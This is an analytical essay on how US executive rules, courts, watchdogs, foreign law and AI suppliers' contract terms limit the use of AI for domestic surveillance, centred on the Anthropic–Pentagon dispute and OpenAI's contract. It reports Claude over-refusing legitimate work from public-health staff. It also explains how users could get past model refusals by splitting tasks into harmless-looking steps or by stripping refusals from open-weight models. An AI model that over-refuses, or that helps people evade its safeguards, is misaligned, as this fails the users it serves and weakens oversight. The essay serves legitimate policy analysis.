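While Congress argues over Section 702, most of the limits on how American agencies use AI are rules the executive branch wrote for itself. Officials who know a classified system can write precise rules for it, update them quickly and discipline staff who ignore them. But the leaders who enforce these rules can also relax them. This matters much more if the leaders themselves order a search for protesters than if an analyst looks up a prospective tenant, because superiors gain nothing by protecting the analyst.

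### The Pentagon's rules for its own staff

DoD Manual 5240.01, which the Defense Department issued in 2016 with the attorney general's approval, sets the basic rules for military intelligence staff who handle information about US persons. The NSA also follows an annex for communications it intercepts under Executive Order 12333, and court-approved procedures for Section 702 data. Under the manual, staff may deliberately collect information about a US person only if it fits one of 13 categories, such as foreign intelligence or threats to safety, and they reasonably believe they need it for an authorised mission. They may not collect it solely to monitor activities the First Amendment protects.

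The manual is stricter about stored data than the 1982 rules it replaced. Under those rules, information counted as collected only once an employee had received it for use, so a computer could hold someone's records for years before they counted as collected. The manual now counts information as collected as soon as an intelligence component receives it.

The manual is less strict about purchased data. One of the 13 categories is publicly available information, which includes anything the public can buy. The Pentagon could therefore argue that a broker's file of phone locations is publicly available. The word "solely" also weakens the limit on monitoring protest. Officials gathered the TALON reports on antiwar meetings to protect military bases, so monitoring protest was not their only purpose.

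Staff must report suspected breaches. Serious reports go through Pentagon oversight officials to the Intelligence Oversight Board, which advises the president. The department can discipline an offender, but the person whose data was misused can't sue under the manual and will probably never learn of the breach.

The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 limits what soldiers may do with the information by making it a crime to use the armed forces to enforce domestic law unless the Constitution or Congress allows it. In September 2025 a federal judge in California ruled that troops in Los Angeles had broken the act by doing police work such as crowd control, and the government appealed. The act would normally stop a soldier from arresting Anna, the invented student, at her march, but it would not stop the military from telling the police about her, because Congress lets the armed forces share information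 they gather in normal operations with civilian law enforcement.

### Banning a use and banning what is unlawful

In October 2024 the Biden administration published rules for AI in national security systems, the *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security*. The rules barred agencies from using AI with the intent to "profile, target, or track" people "based solely on their exercise of rights protected under the Constitution". They also barred them from using AI to "unlawfully suppress or burden the right to free speech".

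President Trump rescinded those rules on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) forbids agencies from using AI to "censor free speech, embed ideological bias, or conduct unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities".

Suppose an official asks a model to search stored messages and list everyone who opposes arms sales. The 2024 rules would have forbidden this, even if no statute did, because the list would be based only on people's opinions. Under NSPM-11, the official's lawyer would instead have to ask whether making the list was lawful surveillance. The government could argue that labelling stored messages is not a query and that buying data is not surveillance. Critics would dispute both points, but the executive branch would decide first, probably in secret.

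The word "solely" weakened the 2024 ban too. An official could get around it by adding a second criterion, such as contact with a foreign target, which nearly every American whose communications are held under Section 702 has had.

A ban on unlawful use covers abuses that nobody thought to list. "Unauthorized" may cover more than "unlawful", since an analyst who broke the Pentagon's manual would be acting without authority even if no statute applied. The White House fact sheet, quoted by MeriTalk, omits that word and says only that agencies will not conduct "unlawful surveillance against the American people". NSPM-11 specifically bans censorship, but a secret list of critics does not censor anyone until an official acts on it.

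The 2024 framework also required agencies to assess the risks, test the system in realistic conditions and train its operators if AI helped classify someone as a suspected terrorist in a way that could affect the person's rights. An agency's chief AI officer could waive these steps for up to a year at a time, but not the list of banned uses. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies would each have had to publish a yearly count of waivers.

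Even so, agencies would mostly have overseen themselves. The "independent" evaluator could work for the same agency, as long as they were not directly involved in developing the system. Agencies sent their lists of high-impact uses to the president's national security adviser. The risk practices were due to begin in April 2025, three months after Trump took office, so there is little evidence of how well they would have worked. Like NSPM-11, the framework gave no one a right to enforce it in court.

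Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, sees "more continuity than change" between the two administrations' policies. In *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, written with Vinh Nguyen, he praises the memorandum for making commanders responsible for how their staff use AI, but questions whether people will trust this White House to apply it. Nguyen, formerly NSA's chief responsible AI officer, supports the memorandum's combination of speed and safeguards but thinks Congress should decide what counts as unlawful domestic surveillance. Both are right that clear responsibility helps, but it helps least when the person responsible is the one who gave the order.

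EPIC, the privacy group, makes a narrower objection in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). NSPM-11 refers to laws protecting the privacy of "American citizens", although many of those laws also protect other US persons, such as the nurse with a green card. Her legal rights have not changed, because the memorandum requires agencies to follow the Constitution and cannot repeal a statute. But staff might read the wording literally and assume that those laws protect only citizens.

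### The policy due in September

NSPM-11 left the detail to a later policy on governing AI in national security systems, which officials had to issue within 90 days, by 3 September 2026. No published text has been found, so it is unclear whether they missed the deadline or kept the policy secret. NSPM-11 also called for a classified annex.

The policy could restore some of what the 2024 framework required. NSPM-11 directs the policy's drafters to stay close to the rules for civilian agencies where appropriate, and those rules include testing and impact assessments for high-impact AI. The Committee on National Security Systems is one of the drafters. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026) sets out its structure and the role of NSA's director as "National Manager" for national security systems. NSA is therefore likely to influence a policy that will also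 bind it.

Even a good policy needs people to apply it. In February 2026, the Pentagon office that oversees responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten posts, Oliverio (2026) reports in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*, citing a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress. The same report found that military AI projects did not always follow the department's guidelines, according to Eisner (2026) in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*. The projects Eisner describes include weapons, so the finding is not evidence about surveillance software, but it does show that an outside auditor can find breaches that the department has failed to correct.

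### American watchdogs in late 2026

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board was the body best placed to examine AI in surveillance. It can read classified files and publish its findings, though it cannot order an agency to stop. It has five seats and needs three members for a quorum. In early 2025 Trump removed its three Democrats, leaving one Republican, Beth Williams. The Record reported that without a quorum the board cannot open new projects, although its staff can continue work the board had already approved. This allowed the staff to publish a report on Section 702 in April 2026, but the board could not begin an inquiry into NSPM-11.

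Two of the removed members, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, sued. A judge ruled their firing illegal in May 2025, but the D.C. Circuit appeals court suspended that ruling in July in *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025). The court later put the appeal on hold to await a Supreme Court case about another agency. On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled that presidents may fire members of independent agencies at will, according to Law360's *High Court Strikes Down Presidential Firing Limits*.

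That makes reinstatement much less likely. LeBlanc and Felten could argue that their board is different because it only investigates and advises. The case was still before the appeals court on 13 November, when the Brennan Center published *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* (James, 2026).

Inspectors general work inside agencies but report to Congress as well as to the agency's head. They can demand documents and interview staff. In 2024 the DoD Office of Inspector General found that an AI policy was still a draft more than two years after Pentagon leaders ordered it in February 2022. Inspectors general can only recommend changes, not impose them. The defense secretary can also block an investigation that touches on intelligence, but must tell Congress why.

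In January 2025 Trump fired inspectors general across the government, including the Pentagon's. A judge later ruled that the firings had broken a law requiring notice to Congress, but did not reinstate the inspectors. Their successors have the same powers but may be less willing to use them for fear of being fired too.

The president cannot fire members of the congressional intelligence committees. Agencies must keep the committees informed, and Congress can cut budgets or refuse to renew powers. *Pulte appointment threatens fragile spy powers deal* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that Senate Democrats warned Trump's choice of intelligence chief could cost him votes to renew Section 702, which lapsed nine days later. But members usually cannot tell the public about classified abuses, and the administration refused even a bipartisan request to publish the FISA Court's March opinion.

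Committees can also use their influence to reduce outside control. Days before Section 702 lapsed, the Republican chairmen of the Senate's intelligence and judiciary committees urged the administration to draft an executive order to fill the gap "if necessary", according to the Congressional Research Service. Such an order could let agencies keep collecting useful intelligence, but it might replace court-supervised surveillance with surveillance under rules set by the president.

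Congress also depends on what agencies report. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said AI could draft a yearly report to Congress in five hours instead of 200, according to Fortune (2026). The Pentagon owed Congress about 1,400 reports in 2020, so the time saved would be useful. But if nobody checks the drafts carefully, a model's mistake could mislead the lawmakers responsible for oversight.

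### An older ban with a court behind it

Some of what the 2024 framework set as policy is already law under the Privacy Act of 1974. With exceptions, the Act forbids federal agencies to keep records "describing how any individual exercises rights guaranteed by the First Amendment". It protects citizens and green-card holders, who can sue if an agency violates it. A stored label that marks Anna as opposing arms sales looks very much like such a record.

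In *Garris v. FBI* (2019), a federal appeals court applied the Privacy Act and ordered the FBI to delete a memo about the website Antiwar.com, because keeping it served no authorised law-enforcement activity. The site's founder knew about the memo only because a redacted copy had appeared online. Most people would never find out about a label in a classified database, and an agency could invoke the act's law-enforcement exception. Bloch-Wehba (2026) argues in *Reinvention Blueprint No. 3* that the act needs wider coverage and independent oversight.

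### Judges and inspectors in Britain

Under Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a minister must approve an interception warrant, and a judicial commissioner must then approve the minister's decision. The commissioner, a serving or former senior judge, considers whether the warrant is necessary and proportionate. In an emergency the minister can act first, but a commissioner must review the warrant within three working days. Bulk warrants, which can cover very large numbers of people's communications, need the same double approval.

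A commissioner can refuse a warrant, which no American internal watchdog can do. But commissioners depend on what agencies tell them. In 2023 the Investigatory Powers Tribunal ruled that MI5, the domestic security service, had unlawfully kept people's data for years without proper safeguards. MI5 had known about the problem long before it told the commissioner in 2019, so judges had approved warrants based on incorrect assurances.

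In 2024 Parliament loosened the rules on bulk personal datasets, which hold information on many people, most of whom are of no interest to the agencies. Keeping one normally requires a warrant from a minister and a commissioner. For data in which people have a "low or no" reasonable expectation of privacy, an agency can now authorise a whole category with a commissioner's approval, then add individual datasets itself. This is sensible for data such as a published telephone directory. Collections of public posts could also qualify, although they can reveal people's politics.

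Under British rules, an analyst needs a further warrant to select intercepted messages for reading by searching for a person known to be in Britain. A question such as "Who is organising the march?" names nobody, so it may not trigger that requirement. Privacy International found that Britain exempts its intelligence agencies from many of its rules on AI.

### What European law requires

*Big Brother Watch v. United Kingdom* (2021) concerned the British system before the 2016 act. The European Court of Human Rights accepted that states may intercept communications in bulk, but required "end-to-end safeguards". A body independent of the executive must authorise the interception, the agency must assess necessity and proportionality at each stage, and independent bodies must supervise the process and review it afterwards. The court found three main faults in the old system: a minister alone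 approved the warrants, the applications did not describe the categories of search terms, and analysts did not need prior internal approval to use search terms linked to particular people.

The court held that the right to privacy applies from the moment of interception and that the intrusion grows as the process continues. A European government would therefore find it hard to argue that a model's overnight labelling raises no privacy question until somebody opens the results. But the requirement about terms linked to particular people has the same limit as the British rule.

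The European Union's AI Act places few limits on intelligence agencies because it exempts systems used "exclusively" for military, defence or national security purposes. Where it applies, the act bans software that infers political opinions from biometric data such as faces, and strictly regulates many police uses of AI. It would also apply if police used an intelligence agency's tool to investigate ordinary crime. EU governments insisted that national security was their own responsibility, but the human-rights court's rules still bind them.

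Suppose an intelligence agency runs a model over stored messages and keeps a ranked list of peaceful protesters.

| Rule | Does it forbid the list? | Who could discover it | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoD Manual 5240.01 | Yes, if monitoring protest is the only purpose | Staff and Pentagon oversight officials | Discipline |
| 2024 framework (rescinded) | Yes, if protest is the only basis | The agency's own civil-liberties officials | An internal report |
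| NSPM-11 | Only if the list is unauthorised or unlawful | Commanders and agency heads | No stated penalty for officials |
| Privacy Act | Yes for citizens and green-card holders, with exceptions | The person listed, if she learns of it | A court can order deletion |
| British law | Yes, if it is unnecessary or disproportionate | The commissioner's inspectors, or the tribunal after a complaint | The tribunal can order deletion and compensation |
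| EU AI Act | No, if the system is only for national security | Nobody under the act | Nothing |

### Logs that show tampering

All these checks require evidence of what staff asked the software to do. An ordinary log provides it only if nobody edits the log. A tamper-evident log links each entry to the one before it:

fingerprint of entry n = H(fingerprint of entry n − 1, text of entry n)

An agency can log each search request with a fingerprint, a short code that a hash function computes from the request and the previous fingerprint. Changing a single character of the request changes the code. If an official deleted Monday's request for a list of protesters, every later fingerprint would no longer match the log. The official could recalculate them all, so someone outside the agency needs a copy of the latest one. The FISA Court could hold it without seeing any of the requests, and an inspector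 could later check it against the log.

This method reveals changes to a log, but not requests that nobody recorded, such as searches made through the FBI's contact filter. To prevent such gaps, the software would have to record each request before running it.

### Reviewing prompts

Reviewers would need to see the full prompt, not just any names and addresses in it. They would also need to see the model's follow-up searches and any standing instructions, because a model that labels messages every night may be following a description somebody typed a year ago.

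Random checks often miss rare abuses. Suppose staff write 10,000 prompts a month and use five of them to look for protesters. Reviewers who read a random 1 percent would have about a 5 percent chance of seeing at least one of the five. They would have to read about 37 percent to raise that chance to 90 percent. Software could select suspicious prompts, though it might miss a request for "people likely to disrupt the summit". Reviewers would also have to report to someone other than the official whose prompts they were reading.

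### Blocking political criteria

An agency could program its software to refuse requests that sort people by political opinion. This would stop careless requests and make deliberate ones harder to excuse. It would also hinder legitimate work, since analysts need to know which foreign officials support a war, and the FBI may need to find politicians whom foreign hackers have targeted. Limiting the restriction to US persons would help, but software often can't identify them.

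Proxies for politics are harder to block. An official could ask about religion, neighbourhood or reading habits instead and might get much the same list. A filter on the prompt's wording would miss this, so testers would also have to examine the results.

### Published counts and outside tests

Agencies already publish counts of their searches for US persons. They could also publish how many people a model had scored and how many of those scores an analyst had opened, though they would struggle to say how many of the people scored were Americans. It would also be hard to infer motive from the new figures, as it already is from the count of the FBI's "sensitive" searches.

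Outside testers could check whether software treats dissent as a sign of danger by giving it pairs of invented emails that are identical except that one writer supports arms sales and the other opposes them. If the writer who opposed the sales consistently got a higher threat score, the system would be using political opinion, regardless of its instructions. The test doesn't require any real person's messages, so an agency would have less reason to refuse it.

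Even if a system scored as fair, an official could still ask it directly for the opponents, so testers would also need the logs. NSPM-11 orders standard tests for national security AI, but it assigns the Pentagon, acting through the NSA's director, and the director of national intelligence to design them. Congress could require the GAO, whose head the president cannot fire at will, to design a second set.

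## Limits set by the companies that supply AI

Most of the people who check how American agencies use AI work for the government, and the president can fire many of them. The companies that make the software are outside the government and can refuse to supply it for some purposes. Anthropic tried this with the Pentagon, which responded by ordering the company's products removed from military systems.

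### Anthropic's terms and the Pentagon's demand

*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes the dispute in detail, based partly on emails between the two sides. US intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through other companies' platforms. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon were looser than its commercial ones. They allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but always barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

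At first, the Pentagon did not treat these terms as a danger. One of its agencies gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the department signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. That autumn, during talks about a new platform, officials told Anthropic to drop every restriction and make Claude available to the military "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept the two bans. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his staff to put "any lawful use" wording into every Pentagon contract for AI services.

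Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on 24 February. He called the company's concerns "understandable" but said other suppliers had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the new wording. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant to protect sensitive systems from products that someone might sabotage. He also said he might use the Defense Production Act to force the company to supply Claude without the restrictions.

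Amodei publicly refused the day before the deadline. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, but repeated his argument that the law had not caught up with AI surveillance. He also said Hegseth's two threats contradicted each other, since one implied Claude was a danger and the other implied it was essential. He offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

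### Two designations and two courts

On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and said no company that does business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. But the formal letter, which arrived on 4 March, covered only customers' use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts, according to *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). That morning, Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the memo justifying the designation, was still negotiating and emailed Amodei, "I think we are very close here."

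Hegseth had relied on two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. In California, Judge Rita Lin (2026) issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March that restored the situation before the announcements but left the Pentagon free to choose other suppliers. Breaking Defense (2026) quotes her as saying that the official reasons appeared "pretextual" and that the real motive was "unlawful retaliation". PBS News reported that the administration then removed the labels and allowed government staff and contractors to keep using Claude.

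Lin permanently set aside the first designation on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it, and had not let the company respond beforehand. Michael wrote in his memo that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin also thought it implausible that officials feared sabotage if they were discussing how to use Mythos, a newer Anthropic model.

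In April the D.C. Circuit appeals court refused to suspend the second designation while the case continued. The judges contrasted the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with the risk of interfering in military procurement during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September they upheld the designation by two votes to one.

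The law behind the exclusion, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers the risk that someone will "manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its function. The majority held that this does not require a bad motive. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the opinion, under which the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority also rejected the free-speech claim, finding that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term and not for its views. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting, read the law as aimed at subversion and deception, and did not think it covered a contractor that openly enforced its own terms.

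The two courts applied different laws, and the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower one. But the courts disagree about why the Pentagon acted. Lin had a memo containing complaints about Anthropic's public statements, so her finding on motive is not easy to dismiss, but the contract dispute was also real.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). On 20 November Morse predicted that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). No decision had been reported by early December,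 so the second designation remained in force.

### The Pentagon's case

Voters choose the president, and Congress writes the laws and pays for the armed forces, but nobody elected Anthropic's executives. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supported the government in court, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that decisions about war must stay with officials who answer to the president and the public. People who like Anthropic's limits might object to those of a supplier with different politics, which could bar the government from using its software to investigate armed militias or to help an ally its owners disliked.

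The Pentagon also says that the law already forbids what Anthropic fears. If so, the ban does little except make Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the answer, a second interpreter of the law. A commander would have to consider what Anthropic might think as well as what military lawyers allow.

Dependence on a supplier is a practical worry too. According to S&P Global, the Pentagon said it could not let a private company dictate how tools are used in national security emergencies. Michael gave two examples in court declarations. He said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the military would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of the bans. He also said an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's role in a military operation, which media reports linked to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January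 2026.

Neither example shows Anthropic blocking anything. Before the designation, Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company did not object to Claude's use in that operation. The call for an exception is still the better example, because it would have given the company a say during a crisis. A ban without exceptions would have been more rigid, but commanders could have planned around it.

Anthropic pointed out that it has no remote "kill switch". The D.C. Circuit replied that the company still shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and that the Pentagon cannot keep using old versions forever. At the hearing in May, one judge called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. That opacity would be a reason to test any supplier's model carefully, and in the California case the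 government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than other models.

These arguments give the Pentagon good reason to buy from another supplier, which Anthropic accepted it could do, but they are less convincing as reasons to punish a company for openly refusing a contract. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that supported Anthropic in court, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling could turn a defence against foreign spies into a way to coerce contractors.

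### Anthropic's case and its critics

Anthropic's simplest argument is that companies may decide what they sell and for what purpose. The Pentagon had accepted the two bans for about two years, and Lin found that government customers had praised Claude throughout that time. Anthropic also knows things about its models that a buyer may not. Amodei warned Michael that Claude might collect more information about US persons than the user intended, a concern about reliability as well as politics.

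The argument that the law leaves gaps is stronger for surveillance than for most other uses. Officials do not count buying Americans' data as surveillance, so "any lawful use" could include building profiles from that data. Anthropic's ban was meant to cover some of this gap until Congress acted. Critics of the company can fairly ask why a private contract should fill the gap, but Congress has had years to fill it and has not.

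Civil-liberties critics think the ban, which covered only *mass* surveillance and only Americans, was too narrow. According to the New Yorker story that Jeramie Scott cites, Anthropic would also have let the military use Claude on material collected under FISA. That material could include the email that Anna, the invented student, sent to Tomas. If the story is right, Claude could have read, labelled and summarised her plans to march without breaking Anthropic's terms, because the government was targeting Tomas. The company's position is consistent with Amodei's support for foreign intelligence, but it leaves one of the largest known stores of Americans' private messages outside the ban.

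A company can also loosen its own limits. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions during the negotiations, and it told the California court that the government's measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026. A smaller company might not have been able to hold out. TechRadar reported a more general objection from Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, who said that people's safety should not depend on trusting either AI companies or spy agencies.

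### OpenAI's contract, term by term

OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February, the day of Anthropic's deadline. It allows "all lawful purposes", but OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists mass domestic surveillance among three uses the company will not support. The post quotes part of the contract, the first version of which barred "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information". SiliconANGLE (2026), citing Axios, reported that this wording did not stop the Pentagon from using personal data bought from brokers.

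On 2 March, after widespread criticism, OpenAI added two sentences. The first bars the Pentagon from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of US persons and nationals, "consistent with applicable laws". The second clarifies that this ban covers "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring", including any that uses commercially acquired personal information.

Two hypothetical requests show how these words might apply. In the first, an officer gives the model phone-location records bought from a broker and asks it to list every American who went to a march against arms sales and report where each of them goes every week. In the second, an officer at a military command is studying a foreign ministry's campaign against arms sales. The officer gives the model a file of the ministry's messages and asks who has been helping to spread its arguments, and the model includes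 Anna in its answer.

The March wording plainly bars the first request, because the officer is deliberately tracking US persons. It makes no difference that the Pentagon bought the records. The original wording might not have barred it. The officer could have argued that monitoring limited to one subject, with a supervisor's approval, was not "unconstrained", since almost any written rule could count as a constraint.

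The word "intentionally" could allow the second request. The officer meant to study a foreign ministry, and Anna appeared in the results because she had written to one of its staff. "Intentionally" works much like the idea of a target in Section 702. If the officer then asked the model to summarise everything Anna had written, the request would look much more deliberate. The officer could still argue that a single summary was foreign intelligence analysis and not surveillance of an American. The published wording does not define "surveillance" or "monitoring".

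The phrase "consistent with applicable laws" could mean that the Pentagon must obey the ban as well as the law, or that the ban covers only what is already illegal. The sentence about purchased data supports the first reading, since agencies say that buying such data is legal, and a ban on only illegal purchases would have little point. That is probably enough for the first request, but for the second request the Pentagon could cite its foreign-intelligence powers, and nothing in the published text clearly overrides them.

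OpenAI says the contract holds the Pentagon to surveillance laws and policies as they stood when it was signed, even if they later change. That would be a valuable protection, because a president can rewrite an executive order in a day. But the published wording gives no dates for the surveillance laws and does not say that later changes are excluded, although it does give a date for the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. The protection may be in a part of the contract that OpenAI has not published.

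The company also says the Pentagon affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use the service without a new agreement. This limit matters because the NSA holds the main store of Section 702 data. But the published clauses do not contain it, and a later agreement could remove it.

OpenAI's staff defended the deal in different ways. Boaz Barak, who works on safety at the company, said the agreement did not permit the analysis of bulk data on Americans bought from brokers. Katrina Mulligan, who leads its national security partnerships, said the Pentagon had "no legal authority to do this". Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage* argues that the government has stretched what is "technically legal" to cover sweeping surveillance programmes. Brown acknowledged that the original wording left open legitimate questions about "novel ways that AI could potentially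 enable legal surveillance". The Intercept (2026) criticised the company's changing explanations. The March additions fixed a fault in the contract, and OpenAI probably would not have made them so quickly without the public argument.

In May 2026 the Pentagon announced eight agreements with AI suppliers. Hegseth's January order suggests that they allow any lawful use, though a supplier could still have negotiated extra limits through a clause like OpenAI's. The text of the agreements does not appear to be public, so outsiders cannot tell whether any supplier did.

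### Microsoft and Unit 8200

In September 2025 Microsoft cut off services that a military customer was already using. The decision resulted from a review Microsoft began after the Guardian reported in August on Unit 8200's archive of Palestinian phone calls.

Microsoft said it respected its customers' privacy and had not looked at the stored material. Its reviewers relied on the company's business records, including financial statements, internal documents and staff messages. These records supported parts of the Guardian's account, including the Israeli defence ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. An earlier review, in May, had found no evidence of harm in Gaza, so the company seems to have needed the journalists' reporting to know what to look for.

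Microsoft disabled some of the Israeli defence ministry's subscriptions, including certain cloud storage and AI services. Its president, Brad Smith, said the company does not provide technology for mass surveillance of civilians. The decision did not affect Microsoft's cybersecurity work for Israel, and its other business with the Israeli military continued.

The archive survived Microsoft's withdrawal of services. The Guardian reported that Unit 8200 had moved as much as 8,000 terabytes of data out of the Netherlands within days of the August story, before Microsoft acted. Intelligence sources told the newspaper that the unit planned to transfer the data to Amazon's cloud service, though Amazon did not confirm this. Microsoft's withdrawal seems to have caused the unit some trouble and confirmed part of the story, but there is no sign that it ended the surveillance.

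### What a supplier can enforce on a network it cannot see

Anthropic had less chance than Microsoft of discovering a breach. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the company could not see the Pentagon's prompts to Claude and had no technical means of enforcing its terms. Claude Gov recorded a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic could not see those scores either. If an officer had asked for a list of protesters, the company would have learned of it only from somebody with access. The two bans had some value as a warning to staff and as something for a whistleblower to cite, but compliance depended almost entirely on the Pentagon's good faith.

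A supplier can also train a model to refuse certain requests. This works even when nobody is monitoring the model's use, and it could stop a blunt request for a list of protesters. But a model often cannot tell who is asking, where the data came from or whether a judge has approved the work. An officer could also split the job into harmless-looking steps by asking for a summary of each email, then the writers' opinions, then a table sorted by opinion. Refusals can block legitimate work too. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, and Anthropic had to help fix the problem. The Pentagon tests each new model before using it, so it could reject one that refused too often.

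OpenAI is better able to check. It runs its models in a cloud service, controls the software that screens their use, and says that staff with security clearances will be involved. If this works as described, the company could notice the first invented request. It would have more trouble with the second, which would look like an ordinary question about a foreign ministry to the screening software. Cleared employees who disagreed with the Pentagon could not freely tell the public what they had seen.

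This kind of monitoring also strengthens the Pentagon's objection. To enforce its terms properly, a company would have to see much of what soldiers and analysts ask and be able to block their requests. The Pentagon could reasonably object to giving a private company that much access to its secrets. An independent inspector could check the same logs but would have no product to sell and no power to switch off a system during an operation.

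The effect of a supplier's threat to withdraw depends on who runs the system. Microsoft could turn off services in its own data centres. Anthropic could not shut down a copy of Claude that was already on a Pentagon network. It could only refuse to supply the next version, which would matter more as the unchanged copy became outdated. NSPM-11, the president's June memorandum on national security AI, also contains a clause against suppliers disabling systems the government uses. A company whose contract included such a clause could breach it by doing what Microsoft did. The D.C. Circuit's ruling adds another risk. Henderson warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk being called a national security threat.

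Rival suppliers weaken all of these limits. OpenAI reached a deal with the Pentagon on the day of Anthropic's deadline, though the deal included some restrictions of its own. Agencies can also use open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and change. An agency could run one on its own computers and remove any refusals it disliked without the developer knowing. Sorting messages by political opinion does not require the best model, and even GPT-4o, from 2024, was fairly good at guessing people's political party. When OpenAI refused to let Unit 8200 use its model directly, the unit built its own.

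A supplier's refusal can still delay a project, raise its cost and make officials explain in public what they want to do. Anthropic's refusal was unusually effective at forcing that public explanation. But its bans would have covered only its own product, which the Pentagon could replace. A law restricting the analysis itself would apply no matter which model an agency used.
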